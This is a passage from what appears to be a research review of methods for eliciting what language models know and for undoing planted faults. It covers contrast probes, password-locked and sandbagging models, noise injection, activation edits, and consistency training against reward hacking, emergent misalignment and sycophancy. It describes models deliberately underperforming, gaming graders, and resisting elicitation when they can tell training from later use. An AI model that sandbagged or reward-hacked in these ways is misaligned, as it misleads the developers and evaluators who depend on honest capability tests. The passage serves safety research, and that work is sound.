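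The methods' objectives make this kind of overconfidence likely. The CCS loss penalises a pair of probabilities of 0.5 even if the question has no answer, so the probe lowers its loss by moving one probability towards 1 and the other towards 0. In bootstrapping, the model's guesses become examples labelled true or false, with no third option. Once a few liberal answers are labelled "true", the model can easily continue the pattern by labelling other answers according to their political leaning. A search for mutually predictable labels, such as ICM, would probably have the same weakness.

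The ceilings avoid this by learning about uncertainty from labels. The supervised probe learned to give political opinions a score of 0.5, and golden few-shot prompts labelled them "indeterminate". Such labels require someone to know in advance which questions have no answer. That is easy for political opinions, but for an obscure physics question it may be as hard as answering it.

This is also the least realistic of the tests, because maths solutions and political opinions are easy to tell apart. A better test would mix easy and very hard questions on the same subject. The bootstrapping result is more worrying, because the method did learn to judge maths solutions but was then just as confident about matters of opinion.

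### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first is to combine many probes, in the hope that truth is among the features they find even if it isn't the most salient. There is some precedent, since the second-ranked direction on COPA identified the right answers when the first did not. The ensembles use 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the first principal components. Their scores have to be combined so that probes pointing in opposite directions don't cancel out.

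In consensus weighting, probes are added to an ensemble one at a time, and each new probe labels the training examples. If its labels match the ensemble's on more than half of the examples, it gets a weight of 1, and otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its labels. For example, a probe that agrees with the ensemble on 20 of 100 examples is reversed and then agrees on 80. This keeps probes from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't favor truth over other features, so if most of the probes partly follow political leaning, their consensus will too.

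The other rule, easy-to-hard weighting, uses the labelled number comparisons. The researchers calculate each probe's AUROC on them, subtract 0.5, and turn the results into weights using a softmax with a temperature of 0.1:

weight of probe i = exp((AUROCᵢ − 0.5) / 0.1) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all probes

Subtracting 0.5 makes no difference, because it changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 gets e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times the weight of one that performs at chance. But combined with 127 probes at chance, it would have only about 41% of the total weight. The weights are always positive, so a probe that ranked every comparison backwards would count for almost nothing, although reversing its ranking would make it perfect.

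The second remedy combines unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. One way is easy-to-hard weighting. Another is to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy ones. The CCS loss should find features that matter in the hard data, and the easy examples' labels should rule out features other than truth.

But a linear probe can satisfy both parts without finding truth. Suppose a toy model has two activations, one that tracks whether a number comparison is correct and another that tracks political leaning. A probe with weights (1, 1) gets every number comparison right, because the second activation is zero on those statements. On political statements the first activation is zero, so the probe sorts them by leaning, and both losses can still be low. Easy labels rule out political leaning only if the model uses the same direction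 for truth in both subjects.

The remedies sometimes did better than the older methods, most clearly on LIAR, where PCA ensembles tracked factual correctness. But the same ensembles tracked toxicity on Civil Comments, and neither ensembles nor mixed training solved overconfidence. The researchers also rescaled the probes so that directions with a lot of variation would not dominate the total. This made results worse on maths problems that included a professor's opinion, perhaps because those directions also carried much of the information about correctness.

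*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) helps to explain why labels on easy questions are an unreliable guide. The researchers trained probes on factual tasks of increasing difficulty. Probes trained on the simplest tasks worked well on other simple tasks but poorly on harder ones, whatever the prompt. Probes trained on arithmetic usually worked better on simple facts when the prompt told the model to assess whether a statement was true. This gain is encouraging for anyone using number comparisons as the easy set, but it did not extend to the harder tasks.

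On one of the harder tasks, even a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of only about 0.8. In such cases, the model may not have worked out the answer, or may not represent it along a single direction, so poor transfer may not be the problem.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar gap between kinds of truth. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes carried over well between five types of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on examples from every domain did well on all of them, including sycophancy, so the model had a direction that worked for all of them. Finding that direction required labels from every domain, which people can't supply for the tasks unsupervised elicitation is meant for.

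The same work found that probes carried over between sycophancy and other kinds of truth much better in pretrained models than in chat models. Since Canavan and colleagues used pretrained models, their easy-to-hard methods may have had an advantage that they would lose on an assistant. (The professor's opinion is a distraction in the prompt and not a lie by the model, so the two tests are not directly comparable.)

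Another approach is to choose the easy examples more carefully. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data in which some prompts tell the model to give the opposite of the correct answer to a question about chemical symbols. The correct answer still counts as honest. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would get these examples wrong, so training pushes it towards factual correctness. Adding examples in which a professor is wrong about which number is larger might do the same for sycophancy. But this approach requires people to know which distraction to include.

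### Removing the distraction first

Instead of choosing among features after training, researchers can try to remove the unwanted ones beforehand. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a way to do this without knowing what the unwanted features are. It changes the normalisation step and leaves the rest of CCS or PCA alone:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out, as should the difference between "Yes" and "No". What remains is what the texts have in common, such as an added word.
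2. Group similar averages into clusters, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Also rescale both groups to the same spread.
4. Train the probe on the result.

The film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" at the end show why this can work. CCS could learn the product of the added word and the label, which ordinary normalisation does not remove. In a cluster that contains only "Banana" reviews, every "positive" text has a product of 1 and every "negative" text a product of −1, so subtracting the averages within the cluster removes the product. The subtraction does not remove the difference between true and false labels as long as each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

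The table gives average accuracy, as a percentage, on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The supervised figures come from a probe trained on correct labels.

| Dataset | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
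| Reviews with Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| General claims, plain prompt | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| General claims, plain prompt | PCA | 66 | 66 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped CCS a great deal but PCA hardly at all. It made no real difference on general claims, where there was no added distraction to remove. The probes also remained sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt described a careful Professor Smith who avoids common myths, CCS scored 76% with either kind of normalisation, 10 or 11 points more than with the plain prompt. Laurito and colleagues accept that their method can't separate what a model knows from what it would attribute to a character.

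The experiments also partly replicate the 2023 work by Farquhar and colleagues. Random words again reduced the accuracy of unsupervised probes to near chance. Alice's opinion also lowered accuracy, but only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed it, and the effect on other models was weaker than in the original. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the experiment with Alice's errors about companies on any of three models. CCS was accurate on all three with either normalisation. How easily a distraction misleads a probe evidently depends a lot on the model.

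The method's first step has a weakness. Both texts in a pair contain the film review's tone, so averaging them doesn't cancel it out. If the algorithm then clustered the reviews by tone, every "positive" text in the favourable cluster would be true, and subtracting the cluster's average would remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues note that the method assumes the averages contain no information about the right answer, which seemed to hold in practice. This would be hard to check on a new dataset without labels.

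Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on the maths problems that include a professor's opinion, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. Perhaps the problems vary in so many other ways that the clusters did not separate by which solution the professor preferred. They did not try the method on all their datasets. LIAR would be worth testing, because both texts in a pair share a political leaning, which is the kind of feature the method should remove.

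A researcher could at least use the ranking of directions that Schouten and Bloem use to see that a dataset such as LIAR has competing features, unless political leaning ranked far above the others.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Canavan and colleagues used known answers to choose each unsupervised probe's sign and the layer it read, which someone with no labels could not do. The probes did badly even with this help, which makes the negative results more convincing.

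A probe trained only on incorrect solutions ranked solutions well, but the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of the ranking held the correct solutions. This complicates the good results. In practice, that decision would be especially difficult with such a dataset, because it would contain no correct solutions to compare. Using correct answers this way also makes comparisons with prompting unfair, because the answers "True" and "False" already have a direction.

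A more serious gap is that the researchers did not fine-tune any models, although ICM's best results came from fine-tuning on its labels. Fine-tuning would probably not correct labels that consistently follow political leaning, since the model would learn to reproduce them, but it might reduce less regular errors. They also did not test weak-to-strong methods, some of which use a confidence term similar to the one in CCS.

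Another limitation is that both models are from the Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, and are far weaker than current models. They also had to judge each item without reasoning, which must make correctness harder to detect. A model that first worked through the baker's sums would already have the right answer to compare with the professor's. The improvement on shell commands from 0.67 to 0.87 with the larger model suggests that size can matter a good deal. But the researchers used only the smaller model for the tests with salient features, so we don't know whether a larger one would also confuse political leaning with factual correctness.

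For lopsided data, the researchers suggest, but did not try, using a weak classifier such as zero-shot prompting to guess the labels, then drawing a more balanced training set from the guesses. In the earlier example with 100 malicious sequences in 10,000, a classifier that flagged 48 malicious sequences and 495 safe ones would produce a flagged set that is about 9% malicious, up from 1% but still far from balanced. A classifier misled by length would select sequences by length rather than by whether they are malicious.

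Before these tests, Shrivastava and colleagues warned that simple unsupervised methods may fail where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong. The datasets also leave out this case. The professor's answers are right half the time, and political leaning on LIAR is uncorrelated with factual correctness, so a method that follows either one does visibly badly. Human beliefs are right much more often, so a method that followed them would be harder to detect. Detecting it would require questions that most people get wrong but whose answers researchers have since established, and a model that had learned those answers without also learning that they correct a popular error.

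## Can the methods recover from wrong starting labels or a model trained to answer wrongly?

The tests so far used sound models and flawed data. A labelling search can also start from wrong labels or use a model trained to answer wrongly. ICM recovers fairly well from a handful of wrong labels. Models trained to answer wrongly are harder to deal with, and nearly all the remedies that work use at least a few correct answers.

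### Starting from wrong labels

ICM normally begins with eight random labels. On a true-or-false task, about half of them will be right, and all eight will be wrong in only about one run in 256. Wen and colleagues thought they might never have seen this worst case, so they tested it by running ICM on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting from correct, random or entirely wrong labels. They then put the final labels in a prompt and measured accuracy on test questions.

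Random starting labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop. A larger drop was plausible because many of the false answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions. Reversed labels therefore resemble the answers of someone who believes those misconceptions, and a language model could easily have continued the pattern.

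ICM can undo early mistakes because it sometimes relabels an example, and it ignores the old label when it does. Suppose the search started with eight wrong labels, has now labelled 100 examples, and returns to one of the original eight. The prompt then contains the other seven wrong labels and 92 later ones. If most of the later labels are correct, the model will probably correct this one. ICM can also correct old labels when it repairs contradictions.

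The risk is greatest in the first few steps, when the model has to predict the ninth label from a prompt in which the other eight are wrong. It will predict correctly only if its own understanding of the question outweighs the examples.

Labelling the whole dataset at the start often leaves the search stuck. If the labels are random, the prompt contains no pattern, and correcting one label hardly improves the next prediction. If they are the model's own first guesses, the prompt may contain a wrong pattern. Suppose nearly every label is "True" and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95 after reading the rest. Changing one to "False" would cut the probability of that example's label to 0.05 and, with α = 50, lower the example's contribution to ICM's score by about 147 points. The search would not try this change, because it only proposes the label to which the model gives the higher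 probability. To escape, it would have to change many labels together, but it changes one at a time except when repairing contradictions.

The test covers only one small model and one dataset, and the dataset may have made recovery easier. If the test used ICM's consistency rule, which relied on golden labels for this dataset, the rule could have spread one correction to several other labels, though it could also have spread a mistake.

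A bigger limitation is that the test used an ordinary pretrained Llama model, so it did not measure how ICM would do with faulty weights.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested CCS and other probes on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given "35 + 21 = 66", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. On product reviews, the model's answer for Bob should depend on whether the text contains any of 2,000 positive words.

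They did this with eight pretrained models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which made 96 quirky models. The mistakes are meant to be somewhat plausible, because if Bob had always given the opposite of the right answer, anyone could have recovered the truth by reversing the output.

The models still represented the right answers when they answered as Bob. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as on Alice's. The difficulty is finding that information without correct labels for Bob's prompts, so the main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This simulates people checking a model's easy answers while it behaves well, then needing the truth about hard questions when it doesn't.

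Mallen and colleagues tried five supervised probes. Logistic regression adjusts a probe's weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations of the false examples from those of the true ones and uses the result as the weights. Linear discriminant analysis also allows for how the activations vary together. They ran the first two again on contrast pairs, and compared all five with CCS and PCA. They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it closed:

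(probe's AUROC − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53)

A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts had 0.87.

| Probe | Trained on | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference-in-means, contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 72% |
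| Difference-in-means | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 60% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The best supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. CCS reached about 0.71 after training on Alice's easy questions, but only about 0.58 after training on everything. On these models, CCS did better when people first picked out the questions on which the model was trustworthy, which undercuts the appeal of an unsupervised method, that it can learn from the hard questions directly. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

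The experiments don't establish why the extra data did harm. One possible reason is that Bob's answers are as consistent as Alice's, so a probe that tracked what the model was about to say would also have a low CCS loss. The probe could also have picked up on the two names, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed" in the film reviews.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. In a separate experiment on Mistral 7B, the researchers varied the wording from question to question, and neither CCS nor PCA closed any of the gap after training on all the data. When they ended every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct, which requires no labels, CCS closed 39% of the gap and PCA closed 67%.

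CCS and PCA did have the advantage that a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones, so a researcher with a few easy labels could tell in advance whether the probe was likely to be accurate on the hard questions. CCS and PCA rarely switched to predicting what the model would say as Bob. Supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers, and their accuracy on Alice's questions showed little sign of it.

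The methods would need correct labels anyway. Mallen and colleagues used correct answers to choose each probe's sign and the layer it read from. When they trained on all questions, they used Alice's labels to set the sign.

Another approach is to detect when the model is answering abnormally, without trying to find the right answer. The researchers recorded probe scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts whose scores were unusual compared with these. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95 using the best probes and 0.90 using CCS. Results were weakest on datasets where the model had not learned to answer very differently for Bob, which suggests that the method detected more than his name. It still needs a set of questions that the model is known to answer normally.

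### Restoring a hidden ability with correct answers

Quirky models give wrong answers of a fixed kind. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a particular worry when developers test whether a model can do something dangerous. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. (A prompt containing a French dictionary would not show that a model already knew French.)

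Researchers built password-locked models, which have an ability but don't show it, by training a capable model on two kinds of example for each task. Examples with a password in the prompt had good answers, while those without it had answers from a much weaker model. Researchers can then try to restore the model's performance without using the password, and they know exactly how much there is to recover.

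Fine-tuning on good answers worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, because the answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits of information, and a model can memorise a few such answers without changing the rest of its behaviour.

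Restored performance also carried over between subjects. In a talk on this work, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025) describes a model locked on both mathematics and programming. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised its maths score to about 30%, and fine-tuning on programming alone raised it to almost 28%. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a subject that had never been locked helped little. For easy-to-hard generalisation, this suggests that training on easy questions may not help much if the model was already answering them as well as it could.

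Sometimes people can recognise a good answer but not write one. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for correct answers. One version worked as follows:

1. Have the locked model answer 640 problems.
2. Keep the 64 best answers, choosing at random among equals.
3. Fine-tune the model on them.
4. Repeat, up to 50 times.

If the model starts out solving 10% of the problems, about 64 of its answers are correct, and the next model learns only from those. If it starts out solving 1%, the next model learns from about six correct answers and 58 wrong ones. The experimental results are consistent with this. The method restored most of the lost performance in programming when the locked behaviour was not too poor, but did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model being imitated could solve almost nothing. A model that produced random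 text did not improve at all.

None of this is unsupervised, because fifty rounds of 640 answers require 32,000 correct verdicts. Those would be hard to get on a task that people can't check.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later compared elicitation techniques on models with a stronger lock, circuit breaking, which also disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. Activation steering, which adds a fixed change to the activations while the model runs, largely failed to restore these models, according to a later summary in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026).

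Fine-tuning worked better in a larger test at AISI and two other organisations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a mixture of sandbagging and harmless models, and another tried to tell them apart. Changing the prompt did not reliably restore performance. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task a model was sandbagging on fully restored performance in all the sandbagging models. Training on tasks where the model was not sandbagging was ineffective, as in the earlier work.

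Harmless models sometimes improved after the same training. This was one reason the second team classified only two of five models correctly, even when it was allowed to train them. An improvement after elicitation therefore does not show that the model had been holding back, because it may just have needed an example of the task.

### Weak labels, or none

For tasks where nobody has even one reliable answer, Greenblatt and colleagues tried demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B. The password-locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Oddly, when a locked model was fine-tuned on answers from the weak model it already imitated, its correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

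Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, got further by combining two kinds of training. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained it to give plausible but wrong answers when told to. They then tried to restore it using weaker models as supervisors, on olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The supervisor wrote example answers for fine-tuning and, in reinforcement learning, judged the model's own. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* gives these figures for the share of performance recovered:

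| Training | Supervision | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning | Answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning | Judgements of a weaker model | Almost nothing on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Weaker model, including Llama 3.1 8B | 88–99% |

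Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to write answers that convinced the supervisor. Fine-tuning the model first made it attempt the problems properly, so there were correct answers to reward. The result of combining the two is the best evidence so far that imperfect labels can restore a hidden ability. But using ten verified answers worked nearly as well and took much less effort.

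These results depend on the model being unable to tell training from later use. When it could tell the difference, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. Ryd and colleagues recommend making training and later use indistinguishable to the model.

The supervisors also depended on human input, since GPT-4o-mini was trained on human feedback. A closer test of unsupervised elicitation would run ICM on a smaller model that developers trust, then fine-tune the suspect model on the resulting labels. ICM's errors would probably be less random than a careless annotator's, but at least the labels would not come from the suspect model itself.

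Some methods restore performance by editing the model's activations. Tan and colleagues locked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in four ways, including circuit breaking, then gave them multiple-choice science questions. They averaged each model's activations on 40 questions, once while it answered honestly and once while it sandbagged, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. While the model was sandbagging, they set its position along that direction to the honest average and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the direction were the first of two activations and its honest average were 4, activations of (−1, 3) would become (4, 3).

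A single edit of this kind at one layer closed at least 70% of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. For a model with 90% honest accuracy and 20% sandbagging accuracy, closing 96% of the gap would raise accuracy to about 87%. The choice of layer matters because later layers may overwrite an early edit, while a late edit comes after the model has computed its answer. On the circuit-broken models, the same edit recovered almost no accuracy at any layer.

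For models that perform fully only when given a password, Tan and colleagues stored the internal traces that the password leaves in the model's attention mechanism and inserted them while the model answered a question without the password. This necessarily restored full performance, because they prove that the calculation is the same as if the password had been in the prompt. Traces of a wrong password in the same format worked equally well, which is a more interesting result.

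The researchers computed the direction without using correct answers, though they used accuracy on 20 questions to choose the layer. They also needed to know how to make the model answer honestly. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the edit could work without any honest run to copy. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose connections changed most under sandbagging raised performance and hardly affected honest answers. Finding those heads presumably also requires some honest behaviour for comparison.

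The simplest remedy is to add random noise to a model's weights. Noise makes ordinary models worse, but *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that sandbagging models often improved considerably before more noise made them worse too, perhaps because sandbagging is easier to disrupt than the ability it hides. Adding noise requires no labels or password, but the researchers recognised the improvement from scores on benchmarks with known answers. Without those answers, there would be no obvious way to tell how much noise was enough, or whether the output had got better or worse.

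### Does a planted fault resemble one that arises by itself?

Researchers planted all but one of the faults so far, through training or an instruction, and such faults may be easier to remove than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues list three differences. A planted lock can depend on one simple cue, while a natural fault might depend on the context in complicated ways. The weak answers that a locked model imitates still include some correct ones for reinforcement learning to reward, which may not be true of a model whose fault arose naturally. Finally, the researchers first trained the underlying model to do the task well, so good answers may be unusually salient to it.

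Some wrong passwords also worked in Tan and colleagues' experiment, which supports the first point. Those models seem to have learned to respond to anything that looked like a password, which would make the lock a crude one.

A short period of fine-tuning may also leave only a shallow change. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, with the lock present from the beginning. Restoring them took two to four times as much data as restoring models that were locked after learning the task. The difference is modest, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial.

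The way of planting a fault can affect the results as well. Mallen and colleagues found that their best probe closed 76% of the gap when they had fine-tuned a small set of added weights, and 69% when they had fine-tuned all of them. (These figures leave out the largest model.)

A remedy can also work for a reason that would not apply to other models. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, the models sandbagged because their system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told them to. The remedies worked by making the models worse at following the system prompt in general, which would not have helped with a model that sandbagged without instructions. The researchers had wanted to test models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any whose sandbagging survived even weak remedies. The models that Ryd and colleagues restored also sandbagged on instruction,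 so their recovery may partly have the same explanation.

Taylor and colleagues point out that their models gave no hint of sandbagging in their written reasoning, because the training had built the behaviour in directly. A model that had to work out when to underperform might leave more evidence, so planted sandbagging may sometimes be harder to detect. They still advise caution about their good results from fine-tuning, since models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal may be harder to restore than password-locked ones.

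There is very little evidence from natural cases. The noise experiments found one unmodified model that performed below its ability without being explicitly told to, which shows that the method isn't limited to planted faults. But the probe that caught planted programming errors did not work on models that ordinary RLHF had made misleading.

Roger suggests a more realistic test, because a password-locked model has seen good answers during training, whereas the worrying case is a model that could work out something new but doesn't. A model that is good at both mathematics and Welsh can probably do mathematics in Welsh without having seen many examples. Researchers could train it to do badly only at mathematics in Welsh, then test whether elicitation restores the ability. His team had not run this experiment as of January 2025.

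## Does consistency training remove a model's bad behaviour or strengthen it?

Most remedies that worked on sandbagging models needed a few correct answers or honest behaviour to copy. Consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself, needs neither in its basic form, because the training targets are the model's own outputs or activations. If a model usually behaves well and occasionally slips, this should make the slips rarer. But a model that flatters its users however they word a question is already consistent, and training it on its own answers may entrench the flattery.

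Africa and Mani found both effects when they tested seven methods on 108 model organisms. Whether the training helped depended mainly on the fault.

### Seven methods and four faults

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three replies and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token |
| Diverse decoding | Generates three replies with different search procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers |
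| Multi-view consistency | Asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured one, and keeps the plain answer if it matches at least one of the others |
| Self-refinement | Has the model draft a reply and then improve it |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model write a reply, score it from 0 to 5 and attach the score |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | Trains the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue |
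| Activation consistency training | Uses the same pairs of prompts, but trains the model's activations to match |

The methods in the top five rows generate pseudo-labels, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on them. The other two methods use pairs of prompts. A "clean" prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is, with the options 5 and 4, and the "wrapped" version might add that the user likes the answer 5.

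Each model had one of four planted faults. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is marked, for instance by writing a program that handles only the test cases. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples, in this case risky financial advice. Models with a spurious correlation rely on a clue that happened to go with the right answer in training. These models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance". The sycophantic models agreed with users who gave a wrong greatest common divisor.

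Each run had three phases:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary model to have the fault, and measure how often it misbehaves.
2. Give the faulty model new prompts and use a consistency method to produce pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on the pseudo-labels and measure its behaviour again.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B reward-hacked about 76% of the time after the first phase. In the self-confidence method, it then wrote three replies to each of 500 new prompts, and the researchers trained it on the most confident reply to each. Activation and bias-augmented training have no separate labelling phase. The 108 organisms came from five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each trained with five random seeds, and two models with 70 billion parameters.

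### How often misbehaviour fell

The table gives the share of runs in which misbehaviour was less frequent after consistency training than before.

| Fault | Five label-generating methods | Bias-augmented | Activation | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 53% | 95% | 100% | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 64% | 95% | 95% | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 35% | 10% | 25% |

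These figures come from the run counts in the paper's statistical appendix, which include the 70-billion-parameter models. Some figures in one of the paper's captions differ because they cover only the smaller models. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs according to the caption, but in 74% of the full count. The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but the appendix counts add up to 682 because they include 160 runs of the activation and bias-augmented methods instead of 80.

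The difference between the columns matters for reward hacking. Africa and Mani report strong statistical evidence that consistency training suppresses it, but that evidence comes from pooling all seven methods. With the label-generating methods alone, reward hacking fell in 72 of 135 runs, and a fair coin tossed 135 times would give at least 72 heads about one time in four. Sycophancy fell in only about a quarter of runs, whether all seven methods are pooled or only the label-generating ones are counted. Runs with no change count as runs in which misbehaviour did not fall, so sycophancy did not necessarily rise in the other three-quarters. The statistical tests also treat the runs as independent, although several methods started from the same faulty models, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

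The average changes were modest for the label-generating methods and much larger for the other two. The next table gives the changes in percentage points for the smaller models only.

| Fault | Rate before | Label-generating | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
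| Sycophancy | 78% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

A fall of 55 points looks like a great success, but it may be partly a side effect of damage. After activation training, the models averaged 28% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, and after bias-augmented training they averaged 26%. Guessing gives 25%. The label-generating methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may be unable to exploit a marking scheme, but it can still agree with whatever a user proposes. (The paper's breakdown by base model gives averages of only 25–42% for what appear to be the same label-generating runs, so its MMLU figures need some caution.)

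Reducing a planted fault also did not make the models safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 after the first phase to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### How choosing among replies can make a model worse

Several consistency methods generate a number of replies and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a simple proposition about when this increases misbehaviour. Write η(s) for the probability that a reply with score s is bad. If η(s) never falls as the score rises, and the replies are independent samples from the model, then:

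P(the best-scoring of k replies is bad) ≥ P(a single reply is bad)

The left-hand side also never falls as k increases. If η(s) never rises with the score, the inequality is reversed, and generating more replies can only help or make no difference. (The main text of the paper prints a strict inequality for the harmful case. The proof establishes only the weak one, which is all that can hold when score and behaviour are unrelated.)

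Suppose half of a model's replies score high and 60% of those are bad, while only 20% of the low-scoring half are bad. A single reply then has a 40% chance of being bad. The highest-scoring of k replies scores low only if all k do, which has probability 1/2ᵏ.

| Number of replies | Chance that the best one scores high | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% |
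| 2 | 75% | 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.9375 × 60% + 0.0625 × 20% = 57.5% |

With more replies, the figure approaches 60%. If the high-scoring replies were the better ones, and only 20% of them were bad, the same calculation would give 30% for two replies and 22.5% for four. So a developer could in principle predict a method's effect by checking whether its high-scoring replies are worse than its low-scoring ones.

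The researchers checked this by sorting replies into tenths by score and measuring the share of bad replies in each tenth. In most cases, the share was nearly the same across tenths. For diverse decoding on the chat version of Llama 70B, for example, between 47% and 56% of the replies in each tenth were reward hacks. A likely reason is that the scores measure how probable or well written a reply is, and a model trained to cheat may produce cheating replies that are just as probable and well written as its honest ones.

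When the curve is flat, selecting replies by score barely changes the share that are bad. The share among selected replies is a weighted average of the shares at each score, so if those range from 47% to 56%, it must fall in that range too, however many replies the model generates. A shift within that range is too small to explain changes of 20 or 30 points. The researchers also varied the number of replies from 1 to 16 for three methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Generating one reply, which leaves nothing to select, reduced reward hacking the most for two of the methods and nearly the most for the third.

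The proposition exactly describes only one of the seven methods, self-confidence. Diverse decoding picks the best of three replies, but they come from different procedures rather than being sampled from one distribution. Self-refinement revises a reply, self-rewarding (as implemented here) scores a single reply without comparing it with others, and multi-view consistency discards replies that change with the format.

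### Training on the model's own replies

To find out how much of the effect was due to consistency, Africa and Mani ran a control with no scoring, filtering or revision. The model wrote one reply per prompt, choosing the most probable token at each step, and they fine-tuned it on those replies. They ran this on four models with five seeds each, for 20 runs per fault.

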